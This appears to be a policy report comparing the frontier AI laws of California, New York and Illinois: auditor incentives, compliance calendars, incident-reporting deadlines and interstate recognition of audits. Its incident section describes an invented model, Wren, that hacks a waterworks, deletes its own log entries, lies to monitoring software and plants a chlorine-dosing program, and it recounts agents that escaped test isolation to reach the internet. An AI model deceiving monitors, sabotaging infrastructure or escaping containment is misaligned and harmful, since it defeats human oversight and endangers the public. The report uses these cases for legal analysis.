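The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat law already required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The regulator approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own.

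The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Technical staff measured the pollution again at a random selection of factories, to check the auditors' readings.
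- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers measured their pollution too. These factories' auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. Individual auditors who worked under both systems also reported falsely less often under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the change. Pollution fell modestly, by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants. The drop came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

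The factories in the experiment received the changes as a package, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. A state that copied only one of these changes might get a much smaller effect.

### How far the result applies to frontier AI

Like the new state laws, the old system in Gujarat gave auditors official approval. Many still filed false reports while their clients chose and paid them. California's designation of IVOs and its registry of auditors may keep out incompetent firms, but they don't remove the incentive to please clients.

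| Change in Gujarat | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | Developer pays; the fee cannot depend on the result | Developer pays; an IVO's fee cannot depend on the result |
| Random repeat checks | None required | None required, but registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None | None |

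California's rules against self-review and job talks during an audit address other conflicts and would not remove the pressure to please a client. The Gujarat results do not suggest that these rules are useless.

Random assignment would be harder with eight developers than with hundreds of factories. For example, there might be only three qualified firms, one of which had advised the developer and another of which employed several of its former staff. Developers would also worry about giving secrets to a firm that audits their rivals. Assignment could still help in a small market, because even with only two firms, neither would gain business from a reputation for leniency if developers could not choose between them.

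Paying auditors centrally would require fewer audit firms. A state agency could collect a fee from each large developer and pay the auditors at a set rate. Illinois's emergency management agency will already be charging these developers for its own costs. But developers would still have other influence over auditors, who need them to provide records, models and perhaps computing credits. A pollution auditor, by contrast, can take measurements directly by putting an instrument in a chimney.

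Repeat checks would work best on facts. A second team could take 20 of Larch's approval records and see whether the first auditor had described them correctly. It would have more trouble checking a judgement, such as whether 30 missing approvals were a material deviation, because two honest auditors could disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat some audits with the same access. They would give this task to an oversight body like the one Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of US public companies.

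More truthful reports would reduce danger only if someone acted on them. In Gujarat, pollution limits were fixed and a regulator could punish the worst offenders, but in Illinois, an honest audit of Alder, the invented company with the weak framework, would still find that it had complied. Miranda Bogen of CDT, who previously led responsible-AI work at Meta, also argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

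Repeat checks would probably be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to add to the existing laws, because developers could keep their auditors. Suppose Illinois rechecked two of eight audits each year, chosen at random, and each recheck cost $200,000, a fifth of the original price. The total would be $400,000, or $50,000 for each of the eight developers. The legislature would also have to give the team doing the recheck access to the developer's records, since the current law gives it only to the auditor the developer hired.

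## One developer under California, New York and Illinois law

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer will have to obey frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois at the same time. Larch, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, has its headquarters in California, an office in New York and customers in all three states. It already follows California's law, so the calendar through 2028 shows what the New York and Illinois laws add.

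### Registering with two states

Larch's first new task is to register. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. California's SB 53 has no such rule.

The two statements contain almost the same information: the company's names, offices, owners and contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. Larch must renew its statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if the information changes materially. Either state can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains false information.

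Illinois and New York also require large frontier developers to pay a pro rata share of the cost of administering their laws, but neither statute gives an amount or a formula. If each state spent $4 million a year and eight developers split the cost equally, Larch would pay each state $500,000 a year.

New York gave the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT will also receive incident reports, publish a list of registered developers and, from 2028, report every year on what it has learned. It can impose penalties over disclosure statements and unpaid fees, but only the attorney general can sue for other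 breaches. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit for AI safety laws a week after the portal opened.

Both bodies are still very small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported DIGIT's first appointment in September, and the attorney general's unit was still hiring in November.

DIGIT can write regulations, including ones that add duties to report or publish information. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks or explain what they changed after an incident. According to Spangler, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such a requirement would probably need new legislation, because the additional duties listed in the Act's rulemaking clause all concern reporting and publication.

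### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that some of Illinois's duties take effect in January 2027 and the rest in January 2028. The calendar below assumes that Larch registers in late December 2026, releases a model called Teal in May 2027 and another in April 2028, and receives its first Illinois audit report in September 2028.

| Date | What Larch does | Recipient |
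|---|---|---|
| By January 1, 2027 | Files disclosure statements | DIGIT; Illinois's emergency management agency |
| January 1, 2027 | Makes sure that its published framework also meets New York's rules | Public |
| End of March 2027, then every three months | Sends a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT; Illinois's agency |
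| May 4, 2027 | Publishes a transparency report with Teal | Public |
| June 2027 | Reports a critical safety incident | The same three offices; Illinois's attorney general |
| By the end of December 2027 | Reviews its framework | Nobody, unless Larch changes it materially |
| By the end of December 2027 | Renews its Illinois disclosure statement | Illinois's agency |
| January 2028 | Retains an auditor; makes sure that its framework meets Illinois's rules | Nobody |
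| April 2028 | Publishes a transparency report with its second model | Public |
| September 15, 2028 | Receives the audit report | Larch |
| By October 15, 2028 | Publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | Public; Illinois's agency and attorney general |
| November 1, 2028 | Tightens its framework after the audit, then has 30 days to publish and justify the change | Public |
| By the end of December 2028 | Reviews its framework again; renews both disclosure statements | DIGIT and Illinois's agency (disclosure statements) |

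The September date is only a guess, because Illinois sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

Larch needs only one framework, because the three laws list the same ten topics and a single page on its website can satisfy all three. One version of each transparency report can also satisfy all three laws, provided the risk summaries are also available in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires.

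Illinois's transparency report requirement starts before its framework requirement. In 2027, the report for Teal must summarise the risk assessments that Larch conducted under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require a framework. Larch has one because California and New York require it.

### An incident, hour by hour

In June 2027 Larch's staff are using Wren, an unreleased model, to write and test software. The three laws cover frontier models that a developer uses only internally. Wren breaks into the control system of a waterworks in Ohio and hides this from Larch.

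| Time | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 7, 14:00 | An engineer in New York notices a gap in Wren's activity log | None yet, since the gap could be an ordinary fault |
| Monday, 20:00 | She finds that Wren deleted the entries during normal work and told the monitoring software that nothing was missing | Wren has deceived Larch outside a test, but the engineer has not yet seen evidence of catastrophic risk |
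| Tuesday, June 8, 10:00 | A backup shows that Wren broke into the waterworks | Larch has reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the 72-hour periods begin in New York and Illinois; California's 15 days probably begin too |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | Engineers find that Wren left a program that could add a dangerous dose of chlorine at any moment | The risk of death is imminent, so Larch has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority |
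| Tuesday, 17:00 | Larch calls the FBI and Ohio's emergency officials, and the waterworks switches to manual control | Larch has met the 24-hour deadline |
| Friday, June 11, 10:00 | Larch's 72 hours run out | Reports due in New York and Illinois |
| Monday, June 14, 10:00 | Larch's safety committee formally concludes that a critical safety incident occurred | Larch could argue that New York's period starts only now |
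| Wednesday, June 23 | Fifteen days have passed since Larch learned of the break-in | Report due in California |

The 24-hour rule has nearly the same wording in all three laws. It does not name an office, and the developer must tell whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, so one set of calls can satisfy all three states. The laws do not clearly excuse a developer that makes these calls from also filing an ordinary report, so a careful company would do both.

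The ordinary reports are short and must give the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident and a brief description. The state reporting forms will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later can amend its report, so Larch does not have to finish its investigation by Friday.

The event is reportable because Wren deceived Larch. If Wren had broken into the waterworks without deceiving Larch, and Larch had stopped it before anyone was hurt, none of the four definitions would have applied. Larch would have had no duty under these laws to tell anyone, even with a dangerous program still running.

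A similar question is whether California's law required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, recounts that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. The answer would depend partly on whether they had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. The law's exception for tests might not apply, because it covers only tests designed to produce deception, and this one measured hacking.

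### The reporting rules compared

The rules below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's final Act. The figure for California's maximum fine comes from BillTrack50's summary.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
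| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Available through public records requests | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |

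New York's deadline is arguable because the statute joins its two starting points with "or". Larch's lawyers might say that the 72 hours began with the committee's decision on June 14 and ended on June 17. But if a developer could always wait for its own formal decision, the words about reasonable belief would have little effect. The bill's sponsor also took the stricter view. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Larch would gain little by winning the argument, because Illinois's clause mentions only reasonable belief and the Illinois deadline would still be June 11.

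Suppose Larch sends all its reports on June 18. It would be a week late in New York and Illinois but on time in California, and it could be fined up to $2 million for the two late reports. If it never reports, the maximum fines for a first violation in each state total $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. A company that feared lawsuits or lost customers might expect to lose less money by hiding the incident, if nobody found out. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the New York and Illinois fines apply only to large frontier developers.

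Location also matters because New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Wren meets this test because staff in Larch's New York office use it. If Larch had kept Wren entirely in California, it could have argued that it owed New York no report. Illinois's reporting clause has no similar limit, although Larch might dispute whether Illinois can regulate an incident with no connection to the state.

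Ohio has no frontier AI law and would receive no ordinary report. It could still get a copy from New York, because DIGIT can choose to pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". Illinois may share reports only with its own legislature and governor, "appropriate State agencies" and the federal government. Narayan therefore proposes that New York share reports across the country through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. But New York can exempt a shared report only from its own public records law, so Ohio law would determine whether a journalist could obtain Ohio's copy.

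### Duplication and divergence

Most of the extra work is duplication. Over the two years, Larch makes 35 submissions to state bodies, not counting the emergency calls:

- eight summaries of internal-use risks, each sent to three states (24 submissions)
- one incident report, sent to four offices
- one audit report, sent to two offices in Illinois
- five disclosure statements, two for New York and three for Illinois

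These 35 submissions contain only 15 different documents. Under California's law alone, Larch would make nine submissions, so New York and Illinois add 26. Nineteen of those are copies of documents that Larch must prepare for California.

The duplication is deliberate, or at least expected. New York and Illinois both provide that their duties apply in addition to duties under other laws, so Larch must still file a document in New York even if California already has it. Both states do allow some substitution of federal rules for their own, which a later section covers.

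Where the laws differ, Larch can usually follow the strictest one everywhere. Incident reporting is the clearest example. Once Larch has written a report for Illinois by Friday, it has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to California, so California's longer deadline matters mainly to developers that the other two laws don't cover.

New York has the strictest wording on frameworks. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas in California and Illinois it must describe how it "approaches" each one. If Larch promised only "appropriate testing" in its framework, it might therefore satisfy California but not New York. If Larch publishes a single framework for all three states, New York's wording could make that framework more informative, but it would not make Larch choose a safer threshold.

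The laws also differ on smaller points:

- If Larch wants to send its internal-use summaries every six months instead of every three, it can choose another reasonable schedule in California and notify the state. In New York, DIGIT must agree, and Illinois's agency apparently must too.
- If Larch lends a model to a university mainly for research, Illinois does not count this as deployment. California and New York exempt only lending for development or evaluation, so Larch might have to publish a transparency report.
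- Larch must keep the Illinois audit report for longer than its other redacted documents.

A lawyer has to find and track these differences, but each is simple to resolve. Larch agrees its schedule with New York, publishes the transparency report and keeps everything for longer.

### Is there a true conflict?

A comparison of the three laws' main duties reveals no case in which Larch could obey one law only by breaking another, although some combinations look like conflicts at first. Such a conflict normally requires one state to forbid something that another demands. These laws contain few prohibitions and mostly require companies to disclose information and keep promises.

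**Definitions.** The laws' definitions differ, for example over lending models for research, so a model can fall under one law and not another. Larch can still do what the broader law requires.

All three laws permit redactions on nearly the same grounds. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) reproduces the New York clause, which matches California's almost word for word. Larch can normally publish one redacted document for all three.

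Illinois also allows redactions needed to comply with "any federal or State law", but in an Illinois statute "State law" probably means Illinois law. If New York required Larch to keep a detail secret, this ground might not cover redacting it in Illinois. Larch could probably rely on another ground, such as public safety, and neither New York's nor California's law currently requires such secrecy.

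Larch has to report within 72 hours, when some of its facts may be wrong. Each law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so Larch can report what it knows on Friday and correct it later.

The state laws come closest to conflicting over the auditor's evidence. California requires registered auditors to keep it for ten years, while Illinois allows a developer to forbid copying. Because Illinois does not require the ban, Larch can obey both states by letting its auditor keep what California requires.

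**An audit that reveals a breach elsewhere.** Larch may have to publish an Illinois report that shows it broke California or New York law. Neither California nor New York forbids it to publish the report, and Larch cannot redact the report just because it fears a lawsuit. It could remove details that would help a hacker or expose a trade secret, but it would struggle to justify removing the whole finding.

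### An Illinois audit as evidence in New York

Suppose Larch promises in its framework that outside hackers will finish testing each model before release. Larch released Teal on May 4, 2027, but the hackers did not finish testing it until May 15. In 2028, the Illinois auditor notices the dates while assessing the company's internal controls and mentions them in the report.

California and New York, whose framework duties were already in force, could fine Larch for breaking its framework in May 2027. Illinois could not, because its framework duty did not begin until January 2028. If Larch's transparency report had stated that the tests were complete, all three states might have a case over a false statement, since Illinois's ban on false statements has no delayed start.

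Larch publishes the audit report in October 2028, 17 months after the release. A lawyer in the New York attorney general's office could then use it in several ways:

1. She could treat the report as a lead. Without it, she might never have known that the test was late.
2. She could demand the test records and the full report from Larch, which has to keep an unredacted copy, and question the staff who approved the release. The auditor must describe the information it reviewed, so she would know what to ask for.
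3. She could use Larch's published summary of the findings in court, since courts generally let one side use the other side's statements against it. The auditor's report might face more objections, because Larch could argue that the auditor should testify in person.

New York's attorney general would still have to prove the breach in court, as in Illinois. An Illinois auditor may conclude that Larch "substantially complied", but New York's law allows a penalty when a large frontier developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the word "substantially". The auditor could therefore leave out a small breach that New York could penalize.

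The audit therefore strengthens enforcement in states that decided not to require one. It also gives Larch a reason to keep the audit narrow. Larch might tell the auditor to examine only 2028, restrict its access to older records by calling them unnecessary, or argue that the late test is not worth mentioning. An auditor that wants next year's contract might agree. Illinois could reduce this problem by defining the period each audit must cover.

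### Burdensome patchwork or national standard?

Critics of state AI laws often call them a patchwork. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's Act as part of "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that New York's law brings "more friction, not more coherence" and moves the country away from a clear national approach.

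The Center for Data Innovation published its criticism in January 2026, before Hochul signed the amendments that brought New York's definitions closer to California's. But Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, published after the amendments, still described the amended law as another unique state standard, citing the 72-hour deadline.

Others emphasise how similar the laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same "core regulatory template" in all three. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that New York and California were setting de facto national safety rules for frontier companies while Congress struggled to agree on its own. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and to approaches abroad.

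Larch's calendar mostly supports the second view. The company writes one framework, one transparency report per model and one set of risk summaries. Suppose each quarterly summary takes 60 hours to write and another two hours to submit in each extra state. Over two years, Larch would spend 480 hours writing the summaries and only 32 hours sending them to New York and Illinois.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reached a similar conclusion in February, when only California and New York had laws. It found that developers were "not yet facing" the large extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. Illinois has since added the audit, which is much more expensive than any of the filings. A $1 million audit, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately deep one, would cost Larch 0.05% of its revenue each year.

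That cost comes from the audit requirement itself, not from inconsistency between the states. A single national law with the same requirement would cost Larch just as much. Someone who thinks audits are a waste of money has a reason to oppose Illinois's law, but making the other states' laws match it would not address that objection.

The fees are harder to judge. On the invented figures above, Larch would pay New York and Illinois a total of $1 million a year, as much as it pays for the audit. Some of that would fund duplicate work, because staff in both offices would read the same documents. But it might also improve enforcement, since one office could notice something the other missed.

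The calendar leaves out two burdens. First, Larch must also obey state laws on other subjects, such as chatbots and hiring software, which may have much less in common. The "patchwork" that Levi and colleagues describe includes such laws. Second, the three states' attorneys general could interpret the same words differently. If New York treated the 11-day delay in testing Teal as serious and California did not, Larch would have to plan for New York's view. Nobody can estimate this second burden until the states start bringing cases.

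The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of 2027. DIGIT can already add reporting duties by regulation. A proposal described in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) would go much further. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give New York's regulators more power to scrutinise how companies develop models. It could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

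Illinois does not license auditors, so the firm that audits Larch there might not qualify in New York. If it could not get a licence, Larch would have to hire a second firm to examine many of the same records. At $1 million per audit, that would double the cost. It would also duplicate the most expensive duty in the calendar, whereas most duplication today involves sending the same document to another office.

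## How states could recognise each other's assessments

If New York adopted its proposed audit law, Larch might have to pay two firms for nearly the same work, because neither New York nor Illinois would have to accept the other's auditor. States could avoid this without waiting for Congress. The table lists their options, from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What a state accepts | Present use in AI assessment |
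|---|---|---|
| Copied definitions | Another state's wording | California, New York and Illinois share most of theirs |
| Common technical standards | A shared way of doing the work | California and Connecticut ask assessors to refer to them |
| Equivalence clause | Compliance with another government's rule | All three frontier laws, for federal rules only |
| Reciprocity | Another state's assessor or assessment | None, but Connecticut must study it |
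| Compact or shared accrediting body | The decisions of a joint institution | None |

### How three states came to share one text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53, and the two bills differed a good deal. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the New York bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. It also covered some cheaper models "distilled" from larger ones, meaning trained to imitate them.

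A New York governor can agree changes with legislators before signing a bill, and the legislature then passes the changes separately. MultiState (2025) noted in October that Governor Hochul could use this power to bring the bill closer to SB 53, which would help answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws. She did, and the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole original article. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the new text often copies SB 53 directly, including most of its opening findings.

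According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Other changes strengthened the law. CSIS notes that New York also followed California in lowering the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50 and in adding loss of control to the list of dangers.

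Illinois then used most of the same definitions. The Daily Herald describes the Illinois law as modelled on the other two, and Dunne (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026) thinks the three states probably coordinated. CSIS reports that lawmakers in different states have worked together and that the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups advise them.

Laws copied from one state to another can still differ in ways that are easy to miss. New York exempts universities in the state that do academic research on AI, while Illinois does not. CSIS lists Illinois's deadline for ordinary incident reports as 15 days, which is California's figure, but the final text from the Illinois General Assembly sets 72 hours. The laws could also become less alike over time, because an amendment in one state does not change the others' laws, and courts in one state do not have to follow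 another state's reading of the same words.

Under shared definitions, a developer still has to make every required filing, but it can use the same evidence to answer the same question in three states. The stronger tools for recognition depend on this.

### What NIST and ISO standards cover

All three frontier laws require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. A good common standard could therefore influence practice in every state without new legislation.

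NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, the best-known American document, groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An assessor can use them to ask who is responsible for a risk, whether the company has identified and measured it, and what the company then did about it. But the framework is voluntary, sets no limit on risk and has no scheme for approving assessors.

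ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out what such a system must contain. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for certification bodies. The general rules bar certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems.

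An accreditation body could check an audit firm against ISO/IEC 42006, and several states could rely on the result. This could help Illinois, whose law requires auditors to follow "best practices" without naming any. The standard would also suit part of the work at Larch, where the auditor must check whether two managers approved each copy of the model weights.

ISO/IEC 42006 would not help with Larch's virus problem, because it covers audits of a company's management system. It contains no test of whether a model can help someone make a virus and no limit on how much help is acceptable. It also does not cover laboratories that only test models. A certificate would also not show compliance with SB 53 or the Illinois Act, because the certifier would have audited against a different document.

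Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when they are done against a standard or a defined set of expectations. States could adopt a standard for company procedures now, but someone would first have to write one for dangerous capabilities.

### What the equivalence clauses accept

Each frontier law has an equivalence clause, but these clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, not other states' rules. California's clause, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires federal standards for incident reporting to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. New York and Illinois use the same phrase.

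| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do officials have to designate a federal rule? | No | No | Yes, one that meets the conditions |
| What must the federal rule contain? | Equivalent incident reporting | Equivalent incident reporting | Equivalent incident reporting, risk measures and outside audits |
| What can it replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
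| Must the developer copy its federal incident reports to the state? | No | Yes | No |

Phillips-Robins and Singer say New York's clause covers the state's transparency standard, but the statute limits the clause to incident reports. Larch would therefore still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law.

Illinois offers more recognition but on stricter terms, because the federal rule must require independent audits of both how a developer assesses catastrophic risk and how it reports incidents. Illinois's own audit does not directly cover incident reporting, so a federal rule that copied it might not qualify. Officials must designate a federal rule that qualifies, but no federal law currently requires such audits, so they have nothing to designate.

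A developer that used the Illinois clause would count as complying with the Act "to the extent" that it met the federal rule. Morrison Foerster takes this to mean that federal compliance satisfies the corresponding Illinois requirements. On that reading, a federal law with no whistleblower protection would leave the Illinois protection in force.

The clauses can also make voluntary federal guidance binding. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated document, it breaks state law if it fails to do so, even if the federal government never intended to enforce the guidance.

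States could extend these clauses to each other by adding "or state" after "federal". Illinois's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than California's 15-day deadline, so California could accept a report that Larch had prepared for Illinois, but Illinois could not accept California's deadline. Illinois would have no audits to accept, because neither California nor New York requires them.

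Another Illinois bill has a wider clause. It would treat a developer as complying with one of its duties if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

### Connecticut's search for partners

Reciprocity can apply to the assessor or to the assessment. A state might let an organisation approved by another state start work without a full application, or it might accept that organisation's finished assessment.

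Connecticut's pilot requires officials to survey, by the end of 2028, the laws and executive actions of other states that recognise independent verifiers of AI safety. They must also recommend legislation for reciprocity "where appropriate and advantageous". Connecticut's legislature would then have to pass any such legislation, and the other state's legislature would have to do the same for recognition to be mutual.

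The survey may find few partners for Connecticut. Illinois does not approve auditors, so it has no approval for Connecticut to recognise, and Virginia has only ordered a study. California is the most likely candidate, since by then it should have published its criteria for IVOs and may have designated a few.

A California assessment would be hard for Connecticut to accept, however. Connecticut's evidence rule lets a developer tell a jury that a verifier has verified its model for a particular risk, but a California IVO's assessment doesn't need to have a pass mark, so the developer might have no verification to cite.

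Recognising the IVO itself would be easier. Connecticut could rely on California's check of the IVO's expertise and conflicts of interest, then examine only the risks, limits and metrics the IVO proposed for the pilot. The legislature would have to decide whether an IVO recognised this way took one of the pilot's five places.

The same Connecticut Act also revised the licensing of engineers and estate agents, and those rules provide models for this. Connecticut can license an engineer from another state if that state's requirements were "of a standard not lower than" its own. An estate agent who has recently passed the national test in another state can skip the uniform part of Connecticut's exam but must still take the rest. A reciprocity law for AI verifiers could similarly let a state accept another state's assessment of the requirements they share and check only the rest.

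### Could a California auditor sign an Illinois audit?

Suppose that in 2029 Larch wants Quill, an invented firm on California's register, to carry out its Illinois audit. Quill may sign the report if it meets Illinois's conditions. The Illinois Act does not require an auditor to hold a licence or registration from any state.

Quill's California registration would not prove that it qualified in Illinois, because California registers auditors without testing their skill. An accounting firm can meet California's competence rule by following its profession's standards and still lack the experience with frontier safety experts that Illinois requires.

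California does not require Larch to be audited. But if Quill also checks the controls that SB 53 requires, it must follow California's rules for auditors. A single audit would then have to meet both sets of requirements.

| Part of the audit | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Frontier safety experience; no financial interest in either direction | Registration; no relationship likely to impair independence; no checking of its own work |
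| Subject | Compliance with section 10 of the Act; internal controls | Whichever controls for California law Larch asks Quill to audit |
| Findings | Whether Larch substantially complied; material deviations and their rationale | Results; whether Larch followed any safety protocols within the audit's scope |
| Other contents | Staff, conflicts of interest, methods, information reviewed, lead auditor's signature | Supporting documentation; limits on evidence or access; remedies where appropriate |
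| Evidence | Larch may forbid copying | Quill must keep it for ten years |
| Readers | Public and state, with redactions | Larch |

Most of this fits into one report, because Quill can add California's items to Illinois's. Larch would have to let Quill keep the evidence. Quill should also give a separate conclusion for each state. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection fall outside section 10 but belong in a full audit of SB 53. A conclusion that Larch "substantially complied" in Illinois also would not settle whether it had broken a promise that California can enforce.

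The saving would be larger if a second state required audits. Suppose two separate audits cost $1 million each and 80% of the work overlapped. One firm could do both for $1.2 million instead of $2 million, but only if both states accepted the firm.

Illinois could make that more likely by accepting another state's approval as proof of competence if that state's test is at least as strict as Illinois's. California's designation of IVOs would suit this better than its register, though Illinois might still want evidence that an IVO can audit a company as well as assess AI risks.

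### How accountants gained the right to cross state lines

American accountants had a similar problem. Each state licenses its own accountants, and those with clients in several states used to need several licences or permits. Now an accountant licensed in one state can usually serve clients in another without applying, paying a fee or giving notice.

This worked largely because the states already agreed on what an accountant should know. A national exam began in 1917, and every state was using it by 1952. States later brought their education and experience requirements closer together by copying a model law written by the accountants' professional body and the association of state licensing boards. A rule added to the model law in the late 1990s said that a state should admit accountants from any state with substantially equivalent requirements. Nearly every state had adopted some version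 of this rule by 2013.

The host state also kept its power to punish visiting accountants, who automatically accept the authority of its board. The home state's board can act against their licences.

The rule first covered individual accountants, and the model law did not extend it to firms that carry out audits until 2014. AI audits depend on a firm's staff and methods as well as on the person who signs, so states would need to decide whether they were recognising the firm or the individual. Agreement between states can also break down when some change their requirements. Since 2025 Ohio, Virginia and other states have let candidates replace a fifth year of university study with more work experience, and states have had to rewrite mobility rules that relied on matching education requirements.

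AI auditors have no common exam, and nobody has settled what one should test. States could copy the disciplinary rule much sooner than they could adopt an exam. Illinois cannot fine an auditor under its Act, but it could require anyone who signs an audit to accept the state's authority. Illinois officials will also be able to report a bad auditor through California's public complaints page, and California could remove the auditor from its register if the work broke California's rules.

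### How insurance regulators came to trust each other

An insurer may sell policies in all 50 states, but its home state does most of the checking that it can pay claims. Other states need to know that the home state does this properly. After a series of insurers failed in the 1980s, members of Congress considered having the federal government do this instead. The state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, responded by adopting minimum standards for state insurance departments in 1989 and accrediting the first departments in 1990.

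Reviewers check whether a state has the required laws and enough qualified staff, and whether it uses its powers. They review each state in full every five years. Most states had earned accreditation by the mid-1990s, and all 50 have it now.

The programme spread quickly because states that stayed out faced a penalty. Under one of the association's model laws, accredited states would generally stop accepting unaccredited states' financial examinations from 1994. An insurer based in an unaccredited state could then face repeated examinations elsewhere, which gave it a reason to press its own legislature for reform. The threat of federal control also helped the programme spread. Despite this rapid spread, Congress's audit office testified in 1993 that the programme still had fundamental problems.

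For AI, a shared body could accredit the assessors themselves or, as in insurance, the state agencies that approve them. Accrediting agencies would expose some of them as short of staff or money. New York's AI office is still very small, and Connecticut's consumer department has no new money for its pilot. Because there are so few frontier developers and assessors, sharing one expert team would make more sense than each state recruiting its own.

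States could create such a body through a compact, a contract between states that each legislature enacts in the same words. A compact is the strongest tool in the table because it can give a joint commission power to make decisions that bind the member states. It is slow to change because members normally have to agree on amendments. Some compacts need the consent of Congress, mainly those that would increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government.

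A less formal arrangement, in which several states accept the decisions of one accrediting body, would be easier to start. OpenAI might support it as an interim step. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, the company said it would prefer federal assessment rules but that California could help establish a national system.

Insurance is the closer of the two precedents. Like insurance, frontier AI has a small number of large companies and a credible threat of federal intervention. But insurance regulators could build on long-established accounting rules, whereas AI assessors still disagree about what to measure. A shared body could probably check independence and record-keeping within a few years, but it would need longer to judge tests of dangerous capabilities.

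### Lenient states and minimum standards

Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. Reciprocity could instead lead developers to choose the most lenient state, because they would need approval from only one.

Dosewatch, the hypothetical nonprofit that tests medicine chatbots in Connecticut, needs 30,000 test questions to support a finding that a chatbot meets its limit of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000. Another state might approve a verifier with a limit of 1 in 100, which takes only 300 questions. If Connecticut had to accept that verifier's work, few developers would pay for Dosewatch's test.

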